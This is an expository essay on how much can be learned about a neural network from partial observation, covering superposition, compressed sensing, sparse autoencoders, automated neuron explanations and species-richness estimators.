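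Calcium imaging can also show quiet neurons. It uses a fluorescent indicator whose brightness changes when a neuron is active, so an experimenter can choose an area first and then see which of its cells fire. *A Detailed Data-Driven Network Model of Prefrontal Cortex Reproduces Key Features* notes that imaging, like recording through a pipette sealed to the cell, often reveals that a large fraction of neurons are mostly silent. But Siegle and colleagues compared imaging with electrodes and found that imaging has its own biases.

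Researchers may also exclude quiet neurons after recording them. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues, 2025) analysed imaging data from more than 1,000 neurons in the mouse hippocampus and left out any that fired fewer than three times per minute on average. That cutoff is reasonable for modelling the population's collective activity, but it would remove a neuron that fires a burst of ten spikes once an hour, for one particular event.

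It is unclear how many neurons are truly silent. Saak Ovsepian has argued that most neurons in an intact brain never fire, but the blogger Neuroskeptic found this claim unconvincing in *Silent Neurons*. The recordings here can't settle the question, because they cover few stimuli and short periods. A neuron that doesn't respond to any of 97 random pictures might still respond to 3 percent of the things a person recognises, which is at least 300 things.

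### When sparse neurons are enough

A feature that affects enough neurons can be easy to detect even if each of those neurons is silent most of the time. Broad categories are an example from the same brain region as concept cells. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who viewed ten pictures from each of ten categories. The similarities between activity patterns reflected the categories, and a decoder could classify pictures it had not been trained on.

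*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* examined 721 hippocampal neurons in 24 people. When its decoding model identified one of five categories, it gave weight to about 72 to 80 percent of the neurons, on average. A small sample is therefore much more likely to reveal that a picture shows an animal than which animal it shows.

Simulated *place cells* are a more extreme example. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Each environment has its own map, in which the same cells may fire in different places. In *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks*, Cocco, Monasson and colleagues (2017) simulated a network of 1,000 place cells with two maps. Each map assigned the cells to locations in an independent random order. Connections between cells with nearby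 locations kept about 100 neighbouring cells active at any time, and this group shifted gradually as the simulated animal moved.

Cocco and colleagues then tried to identify the active map from 33 randomly chosen cells. At a typical moment, only three or four of these cells were firing. Average firing rates did not help, because every cell was active about a tenth of the time in both maps. A decoder that used only these rates was right 49.1 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

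The maps differ in which cells fire together. Two cells may fire at neighbouring locations in one map and at distant ones in the other. For each map, Cocco and colleagues fitted a model to the 33 cells' firing rates and pairwise correlations over 5,000 time steps. They then assigned each new activity pattern to the map whose model made it more likely, and were right 92.8 percent of the time.

The sample is large enough to identify the map because the choice of map changes the relationships among all 1,000 cells. In the miss formula, k is 1,000 even though only 100 cells are active at once, so every sample contains cells that carry the feature. The sample's 33 cells form 528 pairs whose correlations can differ between the maps. If one additional cell fired only when the animal found food, a random sample of 33 would miss that cell about 97 percent of the time, however well the sample identified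 the map.

In real recordings from CA1, a part of the rat hippocampus, the same method was right 85 percent of the time. Firing rates alone gave 81 percent accuracy, probably because many real place cells change their average activity between environments or fall silent in one of them.

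## Can features in superposition be recovered from only some of the units?

A random sample of 400 of a layer's 4,096 units will often miss a feature that only ten units carry, but it will always contain part of a feature spread over all of them. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so features share units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn superposition without training that specifically encourages it.

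One of their networks has to compress five features into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. If the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is inactive on 80 percent of inputs, the network represents the four most important ones as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

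Because the pentagon's directions overlap, activity in one feature looks like weak activity in others. Elhage and colleagues call this *interference*. It does little harm when few features are active at once, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of it.

A network in superposition may still not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a partial phase in which a similar network represents more features than it has hidden units but still leaves some out. Even recording every unit can't recover a feature that the network doesn't represent.

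### Interference in a sample

Suppose a layer of 4,096 units represents 100,000 features, each with a random direction of length 1. The overlap (inner product) of two such directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Choosing the directions differently could not make the typical overlap much smaller. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower bound on the total squared overlap, which implies a typical overlap of at least 0.015 for these numbers.

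The simplest way to read a feature is to take the inner product of the activity pattern with the feature's direction. This gives the feature's own strength plus a small contribution from every other active feature. If 50 features are active with a strength of 1 each, these contributions add up to noise with a standard deviation of about √(50/4,096), or 0.11, so active features are easy to tell from inactive ones.

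An observer with m randomly chosen units has only m entries of each direction. After rescaling these shortened directions to length 1, their typical overlap is 1/√m, and the noise is √(50/m). This table shows what happens if the observer takes the 50 features with the strongest readings to be the active ones:

| Units observed | Typical overlap | Noise in a reading | Correct among the 50 strongest |
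|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.16 | 49 |
| 800 | 0.035 | 0.25 | 33 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 15 |

With 400 units, every active feature still affects the sample, but most of the strongest readings belong to inactive features. There are 2,000 times as many inactive features as active ones, so even rare large errors outnumber the true signals.

A trained network can limit the damage from interference by giving perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, but sampling the units undoes this. Two features that are perpendicular in the whole layer have a typical overlap of 0.047 in a random sample of 400 units, almost as much as two unrelated directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows a similar effect in toy models, where overlaps grow as more features share each unit. Here, sampling raises the number of features per unit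 from 24 to 250.

These figures assume that contributions from different features have random signs and largely cancel. If all 49 other active features shifted a reading in the same direction, they would change it by about 0.77 even with every unit observed. A guarantee that holds for every combination of k active features therefore requires many more units. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout needs a number of units nearly proportional to k² for this, whereas the random noise above depends on k/m.

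### Compressed sensing

An observer who knows the feature directions can do better by solving for all the feature strengths together. Each of the 400 units gives one equation in the 100,000 unknown strengths. Infinitely many lists of strengths satisfy these equations, but the observer also knows that only about 50 features are active. *Compressed sensing* uses this knowledge to find the right list.

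Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, gave a condition under which this works, called *restricted isometry*. Let Φ be a matrix with one row per observed unit and one column per feature, where each column contains that feature's shortened direction. The constant δ_S is the smallest number for which every list c of strengths with at most S nonzero entries satisfies

(1 − δ_S) Σc² ≤ ‖Φc‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S) Σc²

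The condition resembles the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, but it covers every sparse combination of features instead of a finite set of patterns. If δ is below 1 for S = 100, two different lists of 50 active features can't produce the same activity in the sample. If they did, their difference would have at most 100 nonzero entries and produce no activity, which the left-hand inequality rules out.

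This proves that the right answer is unique but doesn't give a way to find it. There are more than 10^185 ways to choose 50 features out of 100,000, so trying them all is impossible. *L1 minimisation* avoids this search by finding, among all the lists of strengths that reproduce the observed activity exactly, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. A computer can do this efficiently by linear programming.

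For example, suppose two units represent three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the observed activity is (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone, with strength 1, would produce this activity, as would the first two with strengths 0.6 and 0.8. Those two strengths sum to 1.4, so L1 minimisation gives the third feature alone. Minimising the sum of squares would instead give all three features, with strengths of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

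Candes and Tao proved that, when k features are active, L1 minimisation finds the right list if δ is small enough for lists of up to 3k features. Random directions meet such a condition with high probability if the number of units is at least a constant times k log(F/k), where F is the total number of features. The logarithm comes from the number of possible sets of active features, because telling more sets apart takes more measurements.

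For F = 100,000 and k = 50, the expression is 50 × ln 2,000, or about 380 units before multiplying by the constant. In theory, with random directions and no noise, L1 minimisation needs about 530 units to recover the active features of a typical input. An observer with 800 units could therefore expect it to find all 50, compared with 33 from the strongest readings. With 400 units, L1 minimisation would fail too.

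With half as many measurements as features, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery only if fewer than about 0.023 percent of the features were active, but in their experiments recovery was exact when up to about 17 percent were active.

### When do these conditions hold?

Sparse activity is essential because overlapping features can cancel. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features in two units, with directions 120 degrees apart. If all three features are equally active, both units have zero activity, just as they would if no feature were active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

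Small amounts of noise are less of a problem. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* shows that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the recovered strengths, provided the L1 minimisation allows for measurement error. The method also tolerates many weakly active features alongside a few strong ones. But neurons' responses vary from trial to trial, so the errors in neural data may not be small.

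Each feature must also be spread over many units. If none of a feature's units are in the sample, its column in Φ is zero, and restricted isometry fails even for that feature alone.

How well this condition holds depends on the part of the network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether a verb agrees with its subject. They searched inside the model's MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the correct verb form almost perfectly when all other MLP neurons were held at their average activity.

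These circuits were about as small as circuits built from learned features. Circuits built from the coordinates of the same blocks' outputs, where nothing singles out the unit axes, were about 100 times larger. A random tenth of the neurons inside the blocks would include only about 20 of the 200 neurons and would usually miss a feature that depended on one or two of them, so sampling is safer at the blocks' outputs.

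In 2012, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky brought these ideas to neuroscience in a review, *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis*. It covers both how experimenters can learn from limited data and how brains process high-dimensional activity. An experimenter's biggest obstacle is usually not knowing the feature directions.

If the experimenter can name the feature, they can estimate its direction by comparing average activity on inputs with and without it. In the example above, the other 50 active features contribute about 50 times as much squared activity as the feature of interest. Averaging over n inputs that contain the feature reduces this background to 50/n. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is then about

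1 / √(1 + 50/n)

About 90 inputs with the feature are enough for a similarity of 0.8, and about 460 for 0.95, provided that there are many more inputs without it. The number of observed units doesn't appear in the formula because sampling units reduces the feature and the background by the same proportion. Observing more units makes it easier to tell whether the feature is active on a particular input, but it doesn't improve the estimate of the direction.

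### Learning the directions from activity alone

Researchers can't name most of a network's features in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to learn them without labels, by reconstructing activity patterns from a small number of active directions. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it first converts a pattern h into a longer list of numbers, called *latents*, and then reconstructs the pattern from them:

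z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is a learned direction, and the matching entry of z is how strongly that direction is active. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σz

while keeping the columns of D at length 1. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the latents, for the same reason that L1 minimisation prefers a small sum. The set of learned directions is called a *dictionary*.

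A sparse autoencoder, however, computes each latent from one weighted sum of the units and a threshold, rather than running L1 minimisation separately for each input. Its readings of individual features are therefore subject to much the same interference as in the table above. Even if an autoencoder trained on 800 of the 4,096 units learned every direction correctly, it would probably fail to distinguish many active features from inactive ones that L1 minimisation could separate.

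Researchers with access to every unit in a layer of an artificial network could test this by training one dictionary on all the units and another on a sample of them. The directions in the two dictionaries have different numbers of components, but researchers could match latents by whether they are active on the same inputs.

### Why rare and weak features get left out

The training objective favours frequent and strong features even when every unit is available. Suppose that a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, with strength a, and doesn't overlap with any other. Without a latent for it, the squared error is a² whenever it is active. With one, the objective is lowest when the latent's value is a − λ/2. This saves (a − λ/2)² on each such input, so the average saving over all inputs is

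p (a − λ/2)²

Giving a latent to a feature weaker than λ/2 therefore never reduces the objective. If λ is small, a feature active on one input in a million must be about 32 times as strong as one active on one in a thousand for its latent to reduce the objective as much. The number of latents is limited, and those for frequent, strong features reduce the objective most. A sparse autoencoder can thus give only a partial observation of a network even if it receives every unit's activity.

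Rare features also provide little training data. A feature that appears in one token in 10 million has only about 50 examples in 500 million tokens of text. Latents can also stop responding to any input, after which they learn little or nothing more. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90 percent of latents stopped responding in very large dictionaries at OpenAI, though countermeasures reduced the share to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

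Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, constructed activity from known features to measure how many of them sparse autoencoders miss. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was at least 0.8.

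In the more realistic version, some features were active on about 6 percent of inputs and others on only three in a million. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 percent. It keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty.

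All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, which gave little indication of how many features were missing. The most frequent 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature activity and the rarer half for only 0.7 percent, so an autoencoder could miss that rarer half, 1,600 of the 3,200 features, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

The same three types recovered almost nothing even when all features were equally frequent, so frequency wasn't the only problem. One of them recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them.

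This was a demanding test. With 20 active features out of 3,200, k log(F/k) is about 101, and L1 minimisation needs even more units than that. Even an observer who knew all the directions couldn't reliably identify the active features on a typical input from 100 units. TopK's success shows that training on many inputs can still reveal the directions, much as averaging does for a named feature.

Common tests on real language models may not detect missing or wrong features either. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a layer of Gemma 2 2B while keeping parts of them at or near their random starting values. On a test of how well a latent's description predicts when it is active, these autoencoders scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing specific facts in the model through the latents, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones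 scored 0.72.

Shi and colleagues caution that only part of each autoencoder was random, and that other tests do distinguish these autoencoders from fully trained ones. In a test on GPT-2 small that required precise control of a known behaviour, an autoencoder with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

### The part that dictionaries don't explain

If missing rare features were the main problem, larger dictionaries should gradually solve it. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied sparse autoencoders of three sizes to Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues report that each explained at least 65 percent of the variance in a middle layer, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

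Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this remainder, often called *dark matter*, in later work on open models. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31 percent for 16,000 latents and 22 percent for a million. Its result never falls below 18.6 percent, however large the dictionary. This limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, so it doesn't prove that some activity is impossible to explain.

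Part of the remainder is predictable. A linear function of the layer's activity explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared size. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, a pattern that random fitting errors would not produce.

Rare features may account for some of this, but Engels and colleagues also suggest a dense component as a cause, meaning activity that is present on most inputs and isn't a sparse sum of directions. The sparsity penalty discourages representing such activity, so training may leave it out even if it is common. Adding latents would then help less than if rare features were the only cause.

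Explained variance is also a poor guide to how much the missing part matters to the model. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, a local dictionary used 593 latents for the direction with the most variance, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. Disturbing that direction after the first token hardly changed the output.

### Features hidden inside other latents

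A dictionary can also miss a feature on some inputs because another latent includes that feature's direction. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is "the word *short*", which is active only when the first is. If each feature had an accurate latent, both latents would be active on the word "short". The sparsity penalty is lower if the latent for *short* includes the direction for "starts with S" and the general latent is inactive on that word, because one active latent then gives the same reconstruction as two.

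David Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption* and found an example in Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead, and removing it sharply lowered the model's score for the correct first letter relative to other letters. Removing that latent no longer had this effect once they had taken the first-letter direction out of it, which is strong evidence that it had absorbed the general feature.

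Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate for first letters reached about 35 percent and increased with the size of the dictionary and the sparsity of the latents. A larger dictionary may therefore find more specific features while making general ones look less common than they are. These rates depend on several thresholds the researchers chose and cover only first-letter spelling.

Training in the style of Matryoshka embeddings reduces absorption. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activity by itself, so general latents can't rely on more specific ones that come later. In one comparison on the same model, this lowered absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but also reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

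Dictionaries with too few latents have the opposite problem, which Chanin and colleagues call *hedging*. They merge features that tend to occur together into a single latent because this lowers the reconstruction error. Someone looking for one of these features would find only the mixture.

### Do different dictionaries find the same features?

If dictionaries recover a network's own features, two dictionaries trained on the same layer should agree. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, changing only the random starting values. Of the latents in one dictionary, 94 percent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a latent in the other.

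Dictionaries of different sizes agreed less. Some latents in a larger dictionary had no close match in a smaller one, and adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by about 10 percent, so it had missed information. But many latents in large dictionaries appeared to be combinations of simpler ones. A second autoencoder, trained on the directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2, explained 55 percent of their variance with about four components each. A feature missing from the small dictionary could therefore be new or a combination of features the dictionary already contained.

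Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) studied which latents reappear when training restarts from different random values. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, where the training objective provides the least guidance.

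The unstable latents were concentrated in groups of dimensions that did reappear across training runs, so they weren't simply noise. Several dictionaries may place rare features in the same set of dimensions but divide that set into different directions. An observer can be fairly confident that the network represents something there, but a description of one latent may not apply to another dictionary trained on the same activity.

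## What can be concluded from explaining a sample of a model's units?

Researchers often study a language model by explaining its units one at a time, usually by describing the text that activates each one. Explaining 100 randomly chosen units is enough to estimate an average over the whole model, such as how well short descriptions fit its units. A single well-tested example can prove that a kind of unit exists. If a sample contains no units of some kind, the model may still have some, but the sample puts an upper limit on how common they are likely to be.

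Suppose that none of 100 units chosen at random from a network responds to insults. We can then be 95 percent confident only that at most about 3 percent of the network's units do. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons in its MLP blocks, so more than 9,000 of them could still respond to insults.

| Random neurons examined without finding one | Number that GPT-2 XL could still contain (95 percent confidence) |
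|---|---|
| 100 | 9,060 |
| 1,000 | 920 |
| 10,000 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 7 |

These bounds hold only if the researcher recognises every such neuron in the sample. If the explanations reveal only half of them, the upper bound after finding none in a sample of 100 neurons is about 18,100.

### Random samples

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To test whether this limit makes neurons easier to explain, they chose 100 at random. GPT-4o-mini described the texts that most activated each neuron, then used only that description to judge which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did. The average accuracy was 0.866, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.91. Neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally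 well averaged 0.605, and guessing would give 0.5.

The interval's width depends on the number of neurons tested and hardly at all on the model's total of 40,960. The width also implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 0.23 across neurons. This could happen if the descriptions worked perfectly for 73 neurons and were useless for the other 27, so the average may not describe a typical neuron.

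Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud noises. Even so, up to 14 percent of the model's neurons, or about 5,700, could lack a clear concept. But if 27 percent lacked one, a random sample of 20 would miss them all only 0.2 percent of the time. Some of the low scores therefore probably came from poor automated descriptions, unless the people inspecting the neurons were more lenient than the test.

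Using equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts also makes descriptions look more precise than they would be in ordinary use. The average neuron in this model is active on about one token in 1,000. If a description misclassified 13.4 percent of both active and inactive tokens, fewer than 1 in 100 of the tokens it picked out would activate the neuron.

The confidence interval accounts only for variation from the choice of neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version of the model from the same random seed, so the interval doesn't measure how much the score would vary between training runs. It also doesn't measure how the score would differ in a model trained on more than children's stories.

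### Explaining every unit

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL rather than a sample. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activity from its explanation alone. Each explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

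Explaining every unit removes the sampling error over units, but each explanation still depends on a sample of inputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. On average, only 64 percent of the words and phrases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanation covered only 50 percent of the words and phrases that activated it. Within this group, neurons with higher scores didn't have better explanations. Because the 300 were a random sample, these averages apply to all 1,700 high-scoring neurons, but not to the other 305,500.

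Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can score well. The score used ten texts per neuron: five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error can show up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 1 percent of all texts contain it, the chance is about 5 percent. EleutherAI, a research group, gives a similar example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" could still score highly.

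When explanations are this unreliable, even explaining every neuron can't establish that a kind of neuron is absent. Some neurons may respond to insults even if no explanation mentions them. Explaining every neuron can also produce false discoveries. If a test for insult neurons wrongly accepts one neuron in 1,000, about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL will pass by chance, so a researcher has to retest each candidate on new inputs before claiming that it responds to insults.

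Automated explanations have improved since 2023. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about 5 cents each, or roughly $21,000 in total. They generated many candidate descriptions per neuron and kept the one that best predicted activity on held-out text. The average score was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for human-written descriptions of a subset of the neurons. But 20 of the 25 test texts were still drawn from the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that weaker activations sometimes matter to the model's behaviour and that the descriptions may not cover them.

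In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) reduced this dependence on inputs by starting from a neuron's weights. They split each weight vector into several directions, each strongly related to a small set of tokens, and combined descriptions of these directions into one description of the neuron. A language model then compared the new descriptions with those of Choi and colleagues for 150 random neurons. The new descriptions had the largest advantage for moderate activations, those ranked between 100 and 500, where they won 63 to 69 percent of comparisons.

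Another approach is to explain a whole activity pattern instead of single units. A *natural language autoencoder* writes a text about the pattern and learns to reconstruct the pattern from that text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that these texts became more useful with training for predicting the model's behaviour, but also contained more unsupported details.

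### Choosing units by their effect

Random sampling is a poor way to find the few units behind a particular behaviour. For example, Arora and colleagues found about 100 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that were enough to control the choice of verb in subject-verb agreement. About 98 percent of random samples of 100 neurons from the model would include none of them.

To find these neurons, Arora and colleagues used pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent". They multiplied the difference in each neuron's activation between the two phrases by a gradient, which estimates how strongly the preference for "are" over "is" responds to a small change in that neuron. This approximates each neuron's effect without removing neurons one by one. They ranked the neurons using 300 pairs and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. If the selected neurons produce the preference, it should remain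 when all other neurons are held at their average activity and disappear when only the selected neurons are.

These tests can show that a particular set of neurons controls a particular behaviour, but they can't show what share of the model's neurons is involved in grammar, or that the selected neurons are typical. The 40 test pairs followed the same four sentence templates as the other pairs, so sentences that don't fit those templates might depend on other neurons.

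Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens. One at a time, they set each neuron in the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models to its average activity and measured the change in loss. About 1 percent of the neurons had larger effects than the trend among the others predicted. The same analysis on common tokens found no such group.

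Liu and colleagues chose neurons for their large effects, so the comparisons with common tokens and with random groups of neurons are more informative than the size of those effects. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, capturing 95 percent of the variance took 0.72 dimensions per neuron for the selected neurons and 0.89 for a random group. This suggests that the selected neurons' activity is partly coordinated.

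Liu and colleagues left out the rarest tokens because the results for them were inconsistent, so their conclusions don't cover the features that are hardest to observe. Changing one neuron at a time can also miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough for a prediction, removing just one has little effect, so both look unimportant.

### Hand-picked examples and strongest activations

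Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most can suggest a clear meaning that does not hold for other inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The neuron responded most to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on Quora questions, and to historical events with dates when tested on Wikipedia sentences. Sentences from novels suggested a third pattern.

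To check whether this was an exception, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 25 neurons at random and looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each one. Two judges read each set of sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction in activation space or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, 82 percent for random directions and 14 percent for randomly drawn sentences. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

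Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest two main reasons: each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together within it. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions, because a figure of 80 percent from 25 sets could easily be off by 15 percentage points. But the result shows that a pattern in a neuron's most extreme sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents that pattern.

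Choosing the neurons by hand also risks misleading readers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that striking examples encourage readers to assume that the image or text shown is typical of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the task, and that other neurons are similar. An example alone supports none of these assumptions. They cite a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers later removed it and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it.

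Showing that a particular kind of unit exists can still be valuable if there was good reason to doubt it. Otherwise, Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating in advance what would count against a claim and showing where an example lies in the distribution of all units. If a researcher presents five easily interpreted neurons, readers need to know whether they were the first five drawn or the best of 5,000.

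### How many kinds of unit remain unseen?

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from the animals they have caught. Most of the information about how many species they have missed comes from those caught only once or twice, because the common ones would have been caught anyway.

Let n be the number of animals caught, f₁ the number of species caught exactly once and f₂ the number caught exactly twice. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is f₁/n. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) proves that this is accurate when n is large. In 1984, Anne Chao proposed an estimate of the total number of species:

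estimated total = observed species + f₁² / (2f₂)

For large samples, this is a lower bound on the true number, according to *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*.

The method also works for words. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) reports that Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Chao's formula then gives at least 23,800 more words that he knew but did not use.

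Suppose a researcher explains 400 random neurons in GPT-2 XL and sorts them into 150 kinds, of which 90 appear once and 30 appear twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of the model's neurons that belong to unseen kinds is 90/400, or 22.5 percent, which is about 69,000 neurons. Chao's formula gives a total of at least 150 + 90²/60 = 285 kinds.

The true number of kinds could be far higher than the estimate. If the model also contained 10,000 kinds with only one neuron each, a sample of 400 would include about 13 of them. Without those 13, the researcher would have seen 137 kinds, 77 of them once, and the estimated total would be 236. The 10,000 extra kinds would therefore raise the estimate by only about 50.

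It is easier to predict how many kinds a somewhat larger sample would contain than how many there are in total. In 1956, I. J. Good and George Toulmin showed that a second sample of the same size should reveal about f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ + … new kinds, where fᵢ is the number of kinds seen exactly i times in the first. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) shows how to extend such predictions to a sample about log n times as large as the original, where n is the original sample's size, and proves that no method can reliably go much further. For a sample of 400 units, log n is about 6, while the whole of GPT-2 XL is 768 times as large as the sample.

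### When units are not like animals

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, whereas an animal belongs to only one species. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) covers the case where each observation can have several features. The estimate is still f₁/n, but it is now the average number of new features that one more observation would reveal, so it can be greater than 1. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) covers both species and features, and addresses whether anything still unseen is common enough to matter. Knowing this may be more useful to an interpretability researcher than knowing the number of very rare features.

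The estimates also depend on how the researcher sorts the explanations. In genetic surveys of microbes, reading errors can make a common species look like a new one that appears only once, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes a correction. Inconsistent descriptions of neurons would likewise make a common kind look like a new one. If 30 of the 90 kinds that appeared once were really common kinds under another name, Chao's estimate would fall from 285 to 180, and the Good-Turing estimate from 22.5 to 15 percent.

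A model also has a finite number of units. *How Many Genes Are Expressed in a Transcriptome?* points out that the right estimator depends on the sampling scheme, and that sampling with replacement assumes an infinite population. If a researcher never draws the same neuron twice, a kind with only one neuron can appear at most once in the sample. If all 400 sampled neurons were of different kinds, f₂ would be zero and Chao's formula would be undefined. A common substitute estimates the number of unseen kinds as f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which would give a total of about 80,000 kinds even if all 307,200 neurons were unique.

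Even an accurate count of the kinds of neuron isn't a count of features. A feature in superposition may have no neuron that mainly represents it, and a neuron for a rare feature may look inactive on every input in the experiment. The estimators can account only for kinds of neuron that the researcher would recognise if one were in the sample.

Nobody appears to have applied these estimators to a model's internal units, but researchers have used them for related questions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's formula to estimate how many useful changes to a prompt a search has missed, and notes that the estimate covers only changes the same search could find. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems language models have learned, and *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* estimates how many different concepts people have.

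### Better ways to search

Dividing the units into groups before sampling them (*stratified sampling*) can reveal more with the same effort. Suppose that ablation, which means removing a unit or fixing its activity, identifies 1 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, or 3,072, as influential. A random sample of 400 neurons would include only about four of them. A researcher could instead draw 200 from the influential group and 200 from the rest. If none of the 200 influential neurons responds to insults, at most about 44 in that group do. If the 200 were drawn from the whole model and none responded, as many as about 4,600 of the model's neurons might still do so.

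Averages from a sample that overrepresents influential neurons need to be weighted by each group's share of the model. For example, influential neurons might make up half of the sample but only 1 percent of the model. If 60 percent of the influential neurons and 10 percent of the others have a clear explanation, then 35 percent of the sampled neurons have one, compared with 10.5 percent of all neurons in the model.

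Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, grouped their results in a similar way. They removed randomly sampled connection weights one at a time and tried to describe the text on which each removal changed the model's predictions. In two models with mostly zero weights, 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero weights had a reliable description, compared with about a quarter of the weights with large effects.

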